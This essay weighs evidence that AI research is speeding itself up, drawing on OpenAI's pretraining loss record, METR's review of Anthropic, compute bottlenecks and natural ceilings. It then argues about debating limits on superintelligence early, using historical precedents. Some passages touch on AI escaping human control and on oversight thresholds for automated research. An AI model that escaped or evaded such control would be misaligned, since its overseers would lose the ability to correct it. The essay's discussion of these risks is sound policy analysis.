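Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's code. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each successive drop in log-perplexity takes a larger increase in computing power.

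As loss has fallen, models have gained new abilities, but nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself could begin as soon as 2027. At the pace of the past few months, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

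The sevenfold figure is high largely because progress in the earlier years was so slow. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through training done after pretraining, and this measure leaves that later training out. The record therefore shows that pretraining started to improve quickly again, but it doesn't show that AI progress in general is seven times faster.

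The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. But that change came in 2024, so it could more easily have distorted the earlier slope than caused a break in 2026.

The loss record is good evidence that progress sped up, but OpenAI credits its acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. It says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, but by its account recursive self-improvement was the smaller cause of the speedup.

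### METR's investigation at Anthropic

More direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark results for released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing data and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

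The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

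The estimate is less firm than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which AI systems handle best.

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a far larger effect, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, but this estimate could also be consistent with progress only doubling. If 55 percent of the work of building a model goes 12 times as fast and the other 45 percent takes as long as before, the whole process goes about twice as fast. Even if that 55 percent went a thousand times as fast, the whole process would go only about 2.2 times as fast. Further acceleration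 would have to come mostly from the work that AI does not yet speed up.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its researchers as saying that they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good part of METR's conclusion on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that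 AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

A rival explanation, which involves no feedback loop, is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same training technique as OpenAI, a year later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) suggested this in response to the METR report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun that year. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the speedup. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025 and has been about steady since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows none.

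This is a serious objection to METR's claim that AI caused the speed-up. It does not apply to OpenAI's loss record, because a base model's loss comes from pretraining, which happens before any training in reasoning. If a feedback loop is responsible, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, whereas a technique that arrived late would raise it only once. A year of data from one company, much of it secret, is too little to tell which explanation is right.

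METR's findings still matter for oversight, because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### What has changed since 2025

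A year earlier, sceptics could say nobody had observed any of this. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good proposed the idea, there were "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that human researchers had conceived every major change in model design from 2023 to 2025, and that loss had followed a smooth curve with no sign of acceleration.

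The smooth curve was never a measurement of loss. El Louadi took the growth of training compute and used a scaling law to convert it into predicted loss, so the line could not have shown an acceleration caused by better algorithms even if there had been one. OpenAI's measured losses now show a sharp bend. (They also show that loss at OpenAI was nearly flat for most of the period he wrote about, so his conclusion about those years was not far off.)

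His other main argument was that progress was getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The test gains are weaker evidence than the rising costs, because scores can't exceed 100 percent and gains shrink as models approach that limit. The rising costs also fit the long record of research getting harder in other fields. According to METR's report, however, progress at Anthropic sped up over the past year without faster growth in training compute.

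El Louadi is still right that no published experiment shows an AI system improving itself over many rounds without people. AI helps researchers at Anthropic, but METR concluded that it cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

### Where AI still falls short as a researcher

AI still mostly assists people at Anthropic, though according to The Indian Express, METR saw some signs that it would soon do more research entirely on its own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's tests show fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. When Ord wrote about METR's measure of task length, the longest tasks in the test took a person 16 hours, and METR did not estimate lengths beyond that. He adds that even an infinite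 score would mean only perfect reliability at the kinds of tasks tested, and that a model could reach it and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

Real work seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the tasks AI completes at these companies are far shorter than the trend implies, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and much research can't be marked that way.

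### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Even if AI became as good as the best human researchers, it would still have to test its ideas, and testing an idea about training usually means training a model. If chips are in short supply, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. This is the compute-bottleneck objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

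Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reduced the objection to one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and careful thought can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and having plenty of one is of little use without the other.

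A small example shows how much depends on this. Let K be computing power and L labour, give them equal weight, and start both at 1. With σ = 0.5, the total research effort is

2 / (1/K + 1/L)

A hundred times as much labour raises effort from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. With σ = 2, the formula becomes

(½√K + ½√L)²

Now a hundred times as much labour raises effort to about 30, and there is no upper bound.

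In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, a software explosion requires only that the returns to research labour outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

One estimate of σ uses 27 company-years of data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and staff from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying a lot more computing per employee, they are treating the two as substitutes. On this reading, σ is 2.58, well above 1.

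But AI researchers need experiments, and useful experiments may have to grow as the largest models do. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of its largest models. Although the price of a single calculation fell, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. They estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

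The same data give opposite answers, and neither is reliable. Because the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this assumption could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

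METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, but this doesn't settle the question, because METR looked only 12 months ahead and the objection is about what happens when AI labour grows far faster than the supply of chips. It would be more useful to look at how well AI learns from small experiments. If a researcher can predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of its size, the same chips yield a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed level of this skill makes no difference to whether an explosion occurs. If AI kept getting better at it, however, the bottleneck would keep easing.

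### Natural ceilings

A shortage of chips slows AI progress, but more factories can relieve the shortage. A natural ceiling would stop progress at some level of capability. Ord distinguishes several such ceilings, some much firmer than others.

The highest limit is on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a hopeless position, and could not forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Resources set the next limit. The solar system has one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow, so a mind that needed the energy of many stars would take a very long time to arise.

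Other limits apply only to a particular technology. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Engineers could get past either limit by switching to another technology, if they or their machines can find one. Training data may also limit progress, because much human skill was never written down. Ord also suspects that progress may level off in fields where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one, because much recent training depends on such checks. Finally, the first systems to improve themselves may have flaws that stall the process before it reaches any of these limits.

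Only in a few cases can anyone put a number on a ceiling. One is the Landauer bound, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 and widely used to train AI, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But an operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, chips could become about 240,000 times more efficient, or roughly 18 doublings, before they reached the limit.

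This bound is a real but distant limit on AI, and practical chips would probably stop improving well before they reached it. The bound falls with temperature, and it does not apply to reversible computing, an experimental approach that avoids erasing information. It also limits only what a machine can do with each joule, so a company can still get more computation by building more power stations.

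### Experiments that take time

A machine might also be far more intelligent than people yet do research only a little faster, because real-world experiments take time to run. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to examine how large this effect is. An artificial researcher chooses from a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. Every test takes the same time, regardless of β.

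The chance of picking a productive hypothesis at each step is β + (1 − β)r, where r is the share of hypotheses that are productive and β is higher for more intelligent researchers. Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligent researcher and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If half of all hypotheses are productive, their chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent researcher makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten is productive, the ratio is 4.8. As productive hypotheses become very rare, it approaches a maximum of 9, the ratio of the two β values.

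Luuk ran six scenarios a hundred times each, and the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. The largest advantage came in a scenario with slow physical experiments, but progress there was still slow. Even a perfect researcher, with β = 1, needed 902 units of time to find everything, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where tests ran a hundred times faster. Requiring permission for some steps cut the superintelligent researcher's advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems may do and know before they restrict intelligence.

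The simulation's point is sound for medicine or materials science, where experiments have to wait for cells and furnaces. But the ceiling itself follows almost directly from the definitions, because a researcher in the model cannot design a faster test, run several at once or get more out of each result, as intelligent people do. The ratio also depends on the β of human scientists, which the simulation cannot measure. If it were 0.001, superintelligence could be 900 times faster and still fit the rule.

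Luuk grants that much of the constraint does not apply to digital fields. AI research is largely digital, so slow physical experiments would limit what a superintelligence could do more than they would hold back its creation.

### Forecasts

Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions. According to Whitfill and Wu, *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, had superintelligence emerging from recursive self-improvement in 2027. Naam notes that in recent updates the project's leaders also expect a singularity fairly soon. thezvi considers METR's findings several months ahead of *AI 2027* and quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal data. Todd found that the company's model Claude would lead its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working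 towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

El Louadi, writing before OpenAI's disclosure and METR's investigation, placed the risks of a misaligned superintelligence five to ten years away or more and gave no date for recursive self-improvement. Naam, who had newer evidence, doubts the early dates because the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI have lengthened far more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. But some forecasts have been too cautious. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

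The early dates depend on the feedback loop growing stronger as AI takes over more of the research. The most direct evidence for that comes from one company. The public cannot fully check this evidence, and nostalgebraist interprets it differently. Preparing for a date in 2027 is reasonable, but there is too little evidence to treat that date as settled.

### Why a high ceiling leaves the question open

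AI almost certainly has natural limits, but how reassuring that is depends on how high they are. If AI levelled off slightly below the best human researchers, a law against superintelligence would have nothing to forbid. None of the limits that anyone can calculate is that low. Chips might improve 240,000-fold before they reach the Landauer bound, and a system could surpass every human long before then.

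A ceiling that high would eventually end growth, but people who want an imposed limit are worried about what happens before AI reaches it. Knowing that a superintelligence cannot become infinitely intelligent does not reassure someone who fears losing control of it. People who think humans should govern themselves would object equally to a machine ruler at any level above the human one. A high ceiling is not an argument against a limit, but it raises the stakes of choosing one, because there are more benefits to give up and more dangers to avoid.

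## The case for settling the question early

If no natural ceiling keeps AI below superintelligence, people will have to decide for themselves whether to stop it there. They also have to decide when to take up the question. Most debates about a technology wait until it exists, which has the advantage that everyone knows what they are arguing about. The argument for treating superintelligence as an exception has four premises:

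1. There is a non-negligible chance that an intelligence explosion will come.
2. Once it starts, people will find it hard to reverse the choices they have made about AI.
3. Agreement on the principles behind such choices takes years.
4. Thought done in advance will still be usable when the time comes.

If all four are true, people should start working out now whether AI should have a limit, and on what principle. The argument also assumes that the debate is worth the effort. Critics of speculative ethics (moral debate about technologies that do not exist) deny this.

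Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the need for early debate seem obvious by comparing superintelligent AI to a superior alien civilisation. If the aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, hardly anyone would suggest waiting for the landing before discussing what to do. The comparison takes for granted that superintelligence is coming, since a message from the aliens themselves would leave little doubt about their arrival. It also understates how much choice people have. Nobody on Earth could stop the aliens from setting out, but a superintelligence will arrive only if people build it, or build the machines that do. Early debate could therefore achieve more with AI than with the aliens.

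### A small chance with very high stakes

Müller's argument needs only a weak form of the first premise. He wrote in 2020 that someone who finds the arguments against a singularity convincing may still be wrong, and that its impact would be so high that discussing it is justified even if its probability is very low.

This reasoning is too permissive, because it would put any story about the end of the world on the agenda if the stakes were high enough, however thin the evidence. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) raised a less familiar objection. People who think it overwhelmingly important to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or development, often support their view with very high estimates of those risks. Thorstad argued that such pessimism tends to weaken their case.

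A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. If it gets through the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is v/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Removing all the danger from one century is worth one century of human life, whether the danger was one in five or one in five hundred, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but also a shorter expected future to protect.

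The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, the same reduction is worth a hundred times as much. Superintelligence might be a danger of this kind, one that humanity has to survive only once, but that claim needs its own evidence. Even without it, the value of a century of human life is large compared with the cost of some committees and seminars. Thorstad's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to giving this risk priority over everything else than to discussing it.

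The first premise no longer depends on tiny probabilities. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, defining it as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date was 2038, and his 80 percent interval ran from three years to a hundred. He compared ministers who choose whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Transformative AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion, so an explosion is less likely than these figures, but only someone very sure of the sceptics' case could call the chance negligible.

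### Easy to control early, hard to control late

The second premise is a special case of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are apparent, the technology is often too deeply embedded in society to control. His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee how it would affect city air. Once people could see the harm, control had become "costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

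Under Collingridge's dilemma, limits on a technology are easiest to impose before investors, employees and armies come to depend on it. But people know least about the technology at that stage, so they are also most likely to put the limit in the wrong place. Advocates of an early limit tend to cite only the first point.

Collingridge wanted people who decide in ignorance to prefer choices they can easily correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For superintelligence, this favours a conditional limit over permission to build. A parliament can repeal an unnecessary limit after some years of delayed benefits, but it may have no way to withdraw permission for a superintelligence that nobody can control. Limits also acquire defenders and can be hard to repeal, but recovering from an unnecessary limit would still be much easier than recovering from a mistaken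 permission.

Late control has worked better than Collingridge expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Governments succeeded in cleaning up cars even though manufacturers had already put millions of dirty ones on the road. Engineers and regulators also learned to manage nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed his dilemma most strongly. They could not calculate the risks precisely, so they built precaution into the plants and the operators' routines. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and its radiation is projected to cause no deaths.

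According to the article, catching up late counts as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change while the rules lag behind. Smog met that condition because the air improved once cars became cleaner. An intelligence explosion might not, because it could happen faster than any legislature could act, and people might be unable to regain control of a system that had escaped it. The second premise is therefore only as strong as the case for rapid growth. If AI advances slowly and people can still switch it off, the record of cars and reactors is a reasonable guide.

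The article also places AI among the technologies that are especially hard to regulate. Like "nanotechnology" and "synthetic biology", the term covers many different activities, so rules aimed at AI as a whole are likely to catch harmless work and miss dangerous work. Small technical advances can also evade such rules, as they evaded clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. These problems are a much stronger reason to take time over the legal wording of a limit than to delay deciding its purpose.

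### How long agreement takes

Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* argues for a set of rules called the Singularity Principles and says work on them should start at once, even if AI with human-level general intelligence is 20 or 30 years away, because powerful interests have to change direction first. Governments, for example, knew about the threat of runaway climate change for decades before they took significant action.

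People can act much faster when they are frightened. In the 1970s, molecular biologists halted a line of genetic experiments about a year after some of them first warned of the dangers. But according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, such research is unusually easy to control. The scientists form small, close networks, and public agencies fund much of their work and can attach conditions to the money. AI companies, by contrast, have private money and compete with one another, and their governments see AI as a source of military power.

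A House of Lords debate in January 2026 on an international moratorium on superintelligence illustrates how far apart even sympathetic people are (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable and instead supported a proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until machines could have wisdom and love as well as intelligence, with safeguards to shut them down safely. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara wanted an assurance that the government would not suppress the technology at all. The Bishop and Lord Stevenson disagreed about whether a limit would be right, while Baroness Neville-Jones and Lord Tarassenko mainly doubted that it would work. A commission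 could make progress on whether a limit would be right even while people still disagreed about whether it would work.

Ord gives the best reply to those who would rely on speed in an emergency. He argues that the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are upon us, and that by then only the bluntest responses will be available. Good solutions in arms control have taken long thought. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord described one that few people would have thought of in the first week of a crisis. To prove that they had destroyed their bombers, the parties to one agreement could saw the aircraft in half with a huge circular saw, where the other side's spy planes would see it.

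### Whether early thought keeps its value

Ord also made the best objection to the fourth premise. In a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risk, he compared people looking into the future to nearsighted people, who cannot make out the shape of distant things. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another danger mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

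Other kinds of work gain from being early. If a movement or a field is heading in the wrong direction, a correction is worth more the sooner it comes. An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, each of which must finish before the next can start. Ord was least sure of this last effect, since examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. But he thought early work on direction or growth could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

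The debate about limits includes both questions of direction and specific questions. Whether anyone should build a superintelligence is a question of direction, because the answer affects what thousands of researchers should spend their careers on. How many chips a company may use without a licence is a specific question, and an answer from 2014 would be useless today.

Ord later added an argument from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt for also doing some specific work early. If superintelligence comes sooner than expected, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them will matter more. Suppose 100 people will have worked on the problem if superintelligence comes soon, and 10,000 if it comes late. Suppose also that the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already working. An extra person achieves a hundred times as much in the early case. Even if that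 case has only a 10 percent chance, preparing for it is worth about eleven times as much as preparing for the late one.

Time has also weakened Ord's original objection. In 2014 he relied on a survey that asked when there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI. The median answer was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, so he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His own median estimate for transformative AI is now about twelve years away. People can see an event more clearly as it gets closer, so they have less reason to postpone detailed work.

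The philosopher James Moor offered a more modest version of the fourth premise. In a 2005 paper on why emerging technologies need better ethics, he argued that people should keep revising their ethics as they learn more about a technology. They cannot finish the work before the technology arrives, because they cannot foresee its consequences, and if they wait until afterwards, the damage may be done. On this view, early debate produces a first draft, and a principle such as people's right to govern themselves would survive many revisions because it does not depend on how the machine works. Transpolitica adds that such principles would also apply to other powerful technologies, including biotechnology, so the work would not be wasted if superintelligence never came.

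### The 14-day rule

The best historical test of the argument is a limit on embryo research that a British committee proposed decades before any scientist could have broken it. The government set up the committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In 1984 it proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, a limit that an American advisory board had anticipated in 1979. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990.

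According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), scientists at the time could not grow embryos beyond five or six days. In the Lords debate, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath gave the figure as two days. Research teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller University reached 14 days in 2016, 26 years after the law was passed.

The committee asked how it is right to treat an embryo. It did not try to say when human life or personhood begins, the question on which agreement was least likely. Two facts about development guided its choice of date. An early embryo cannot feel pain, and the primitive streak appears at about 14 days. The committee took this band of cells to mark the emergence of a single definite individual, but it did not claim that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo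 research* (2026) quotes a practical reason that Warnock later gave for using a number: "everyone can count up to 14".

Since 2016 the rule has held back research. Scientists now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it, and they know little about what happens between then and about day 28, when tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available. Studying that period might help explain miscarriage and some heart defects. The British regulator has recommended extending the limit, and some scientists and ethicists propose 28 days. Others reply that research on the second week has barely begun, and that an embryo in a dish may not develop as it would in the womb. In 2017 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no strong reason to change the rule, and it is now reviewing it again. In December 2026 its public dialogue pages still described the limit as in place and its future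 as undecided.

So far the 14-day rule has held for ten years under pressure. Even when the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, the new law kept the 14-day maximum, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports.

The definition of an embryo turned out to be the weak point. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that mimic early embryos, and these models fall outside the British law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks that treating them as embryos would be disproportionate, and notes that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted such research in Australia. It recommends a separate legal status for them, with a ban on implanting them. The committee's central idea, that an embryo deserves some but not absolute protection, is still useful in that debate,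 though the committee's wording is not, roughly as Moor would have expected.

This is good evidence for the third and fourth premises. A single country with a respected committee took eight years to go from first meeting to statute, and the committee's thinking was still usable a generation later. It also fits Collingridge's account, because in 1984 no laboratory had a research programme that the limit would have ended. Lord Hunt cited Warnock for this reason in the Lords and credited the point to Baroness Harding, who had also argued that settling the moral question early gave British embryo research a competitive advantage.

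The embryo research rule is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. Inspectors can count days, but there is no agreed measure of how close a system is to superintelligence. Embryo research also offers no military advantage, and a laboratory that broke the rule would not gain the power to prevent its enforcement. The case therefore provides little evidence about the second premise. It is also a single example, chosen because it succeeded, and it leaves out early limits that failed, such as the cloning laws that researchers sidestepped.

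### Asilomar and the secret of fission

In the 1970s, some molecular biologists halted their experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the estimated danger. The halt was a conditional limit, and it ended when the condition was met. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, so the conference never settled whether anything should be permanently forbidden.

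The feared disaster did not happen. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the episode as a possible success, but points out that the experts knew too little to calculate the danger. They may have managed the risk well, or they may have gambled and been lucky. For the debate about AI, the episode is stronger evidence that a small profession whose members trust one another can stop work for a while.

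The physicist Leo Szilard tried on his own to limit the spread of nuclear research. He conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing their results on fission, but the attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists began to withhold results in 1940, after the war had started, and this kept useful measurements from German scientists.

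Szilard foresaw the danger as early as anyone could have, but that did not help him as long as a single rival could ignore the request. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. That warning helped start the American project that built one first, which is even more awkward for the argument.

### What early debate about superintelligence achieved

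Years of debate about superintelligence have helped people prepare for a decision on limits, but have not yet produced a binding limit. The debate's clearest result is a field of experts. Ord recalls that when he met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. The idea of a limit has also reached parliaments. According to Hansard, Lord Hunt said in the Lords debate that Demis Hassabis would support a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined.

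A serious objection to this case is that the people who warned about superintelligence helped to bring it closer. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

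Altman had a motive to tease a critic, and nobody can know how AI would have developed without these writers. Computing power would have become cheap anyway, and someone would probably have tried to use it this way, perhaps some years later. But the mechanism is believable. A reader who learns that superintelligence is possible, enormously valuable and dangerous in careless hands has a reason to build it before someone careless does, and in this the mechanism resembles Szilard's letter.

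The charge applies mainly to a debate about how to build superintelligence well. Much of the early writing was of that kind: Good wanted the machine soon, and Yudkowsky's institute spent its first years hoping to build a safe one itself. The Warnock committee asked whether scientists should be allowed to do certain research and for how long, which gives nobody a reason to be first. A debate about limits is also unlikely to repeat whatever harm early publicity did, because several of the world's richest companies are now openly trying to build a superintelligence and already know what it might be worth.

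## The case against debating it early

Some objections to an early debate about limits on AI apply to the discussion itself, which may take attention away from present problems. Others apply only to binding rules, which may turn out to be wrong and hard to remove. Someone who fears bad rules can still want philosophers, legislators and the public to argue about superintelligence now.

### When "if" becomes "then"

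Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), the best-known attack on speculative ethics, is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement. It describes a pattern of argument in which people start from a technology that might be possible, drop the "if", and conclude that a consequence of it demands attention today. For example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann, a philosopher of science, warned that this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts such research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

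He thought such arguments mislead people about what is likely and waste moral concern, which is scarce. Ethicists discussed machines that could read thoughts but gave much less attention to deep-brain stimulation, which was already altering patients' moods as well as their movements.

One of Nordmann's examples was Nick Bostrom's claim that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that this reverses the burden of proof, since being unable to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen. Nordmann was right about the inference, but Bostrom's conclusion has held up better than his argument for it. Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI, 2038, falls well within those 50 years.

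The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever matters most, and that a rule against speculation would exclude some of their most important projects and leave science without moral guidance. An unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, accepted that ethics has always needed thought experiments and hypothetical cases, but argued that calls for early reflection ignore how else the time could be used. Time spent on mind-reading machines left less for remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how doctors and hospitals treat people.

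Roache held that ethicists should do whatever is most valuable, which requires them to compare a speculative topic with the work they would otherwise do. Nordmann and Rip asked for the same comparison, so the two sides nearly agreed on a test. They still differ over how likely and how important each possible future is, and the answer varies by technology and changes with new evidence.

The situation for AI has changed a great deal since Nordmann objected to early debate. He made an exception for climate change because people had first satisfied themselves that the warming was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. He also thought critics could properly examine the visions behind research that someone was already funding. Superintelligence now meets that second condition, since AI companies are paying for research meant to build it. Nordmann wanted people to stop asking what the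 future will bring and instead ask, "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" People who debate limits on AI are asking that question about plans the companies have announced.

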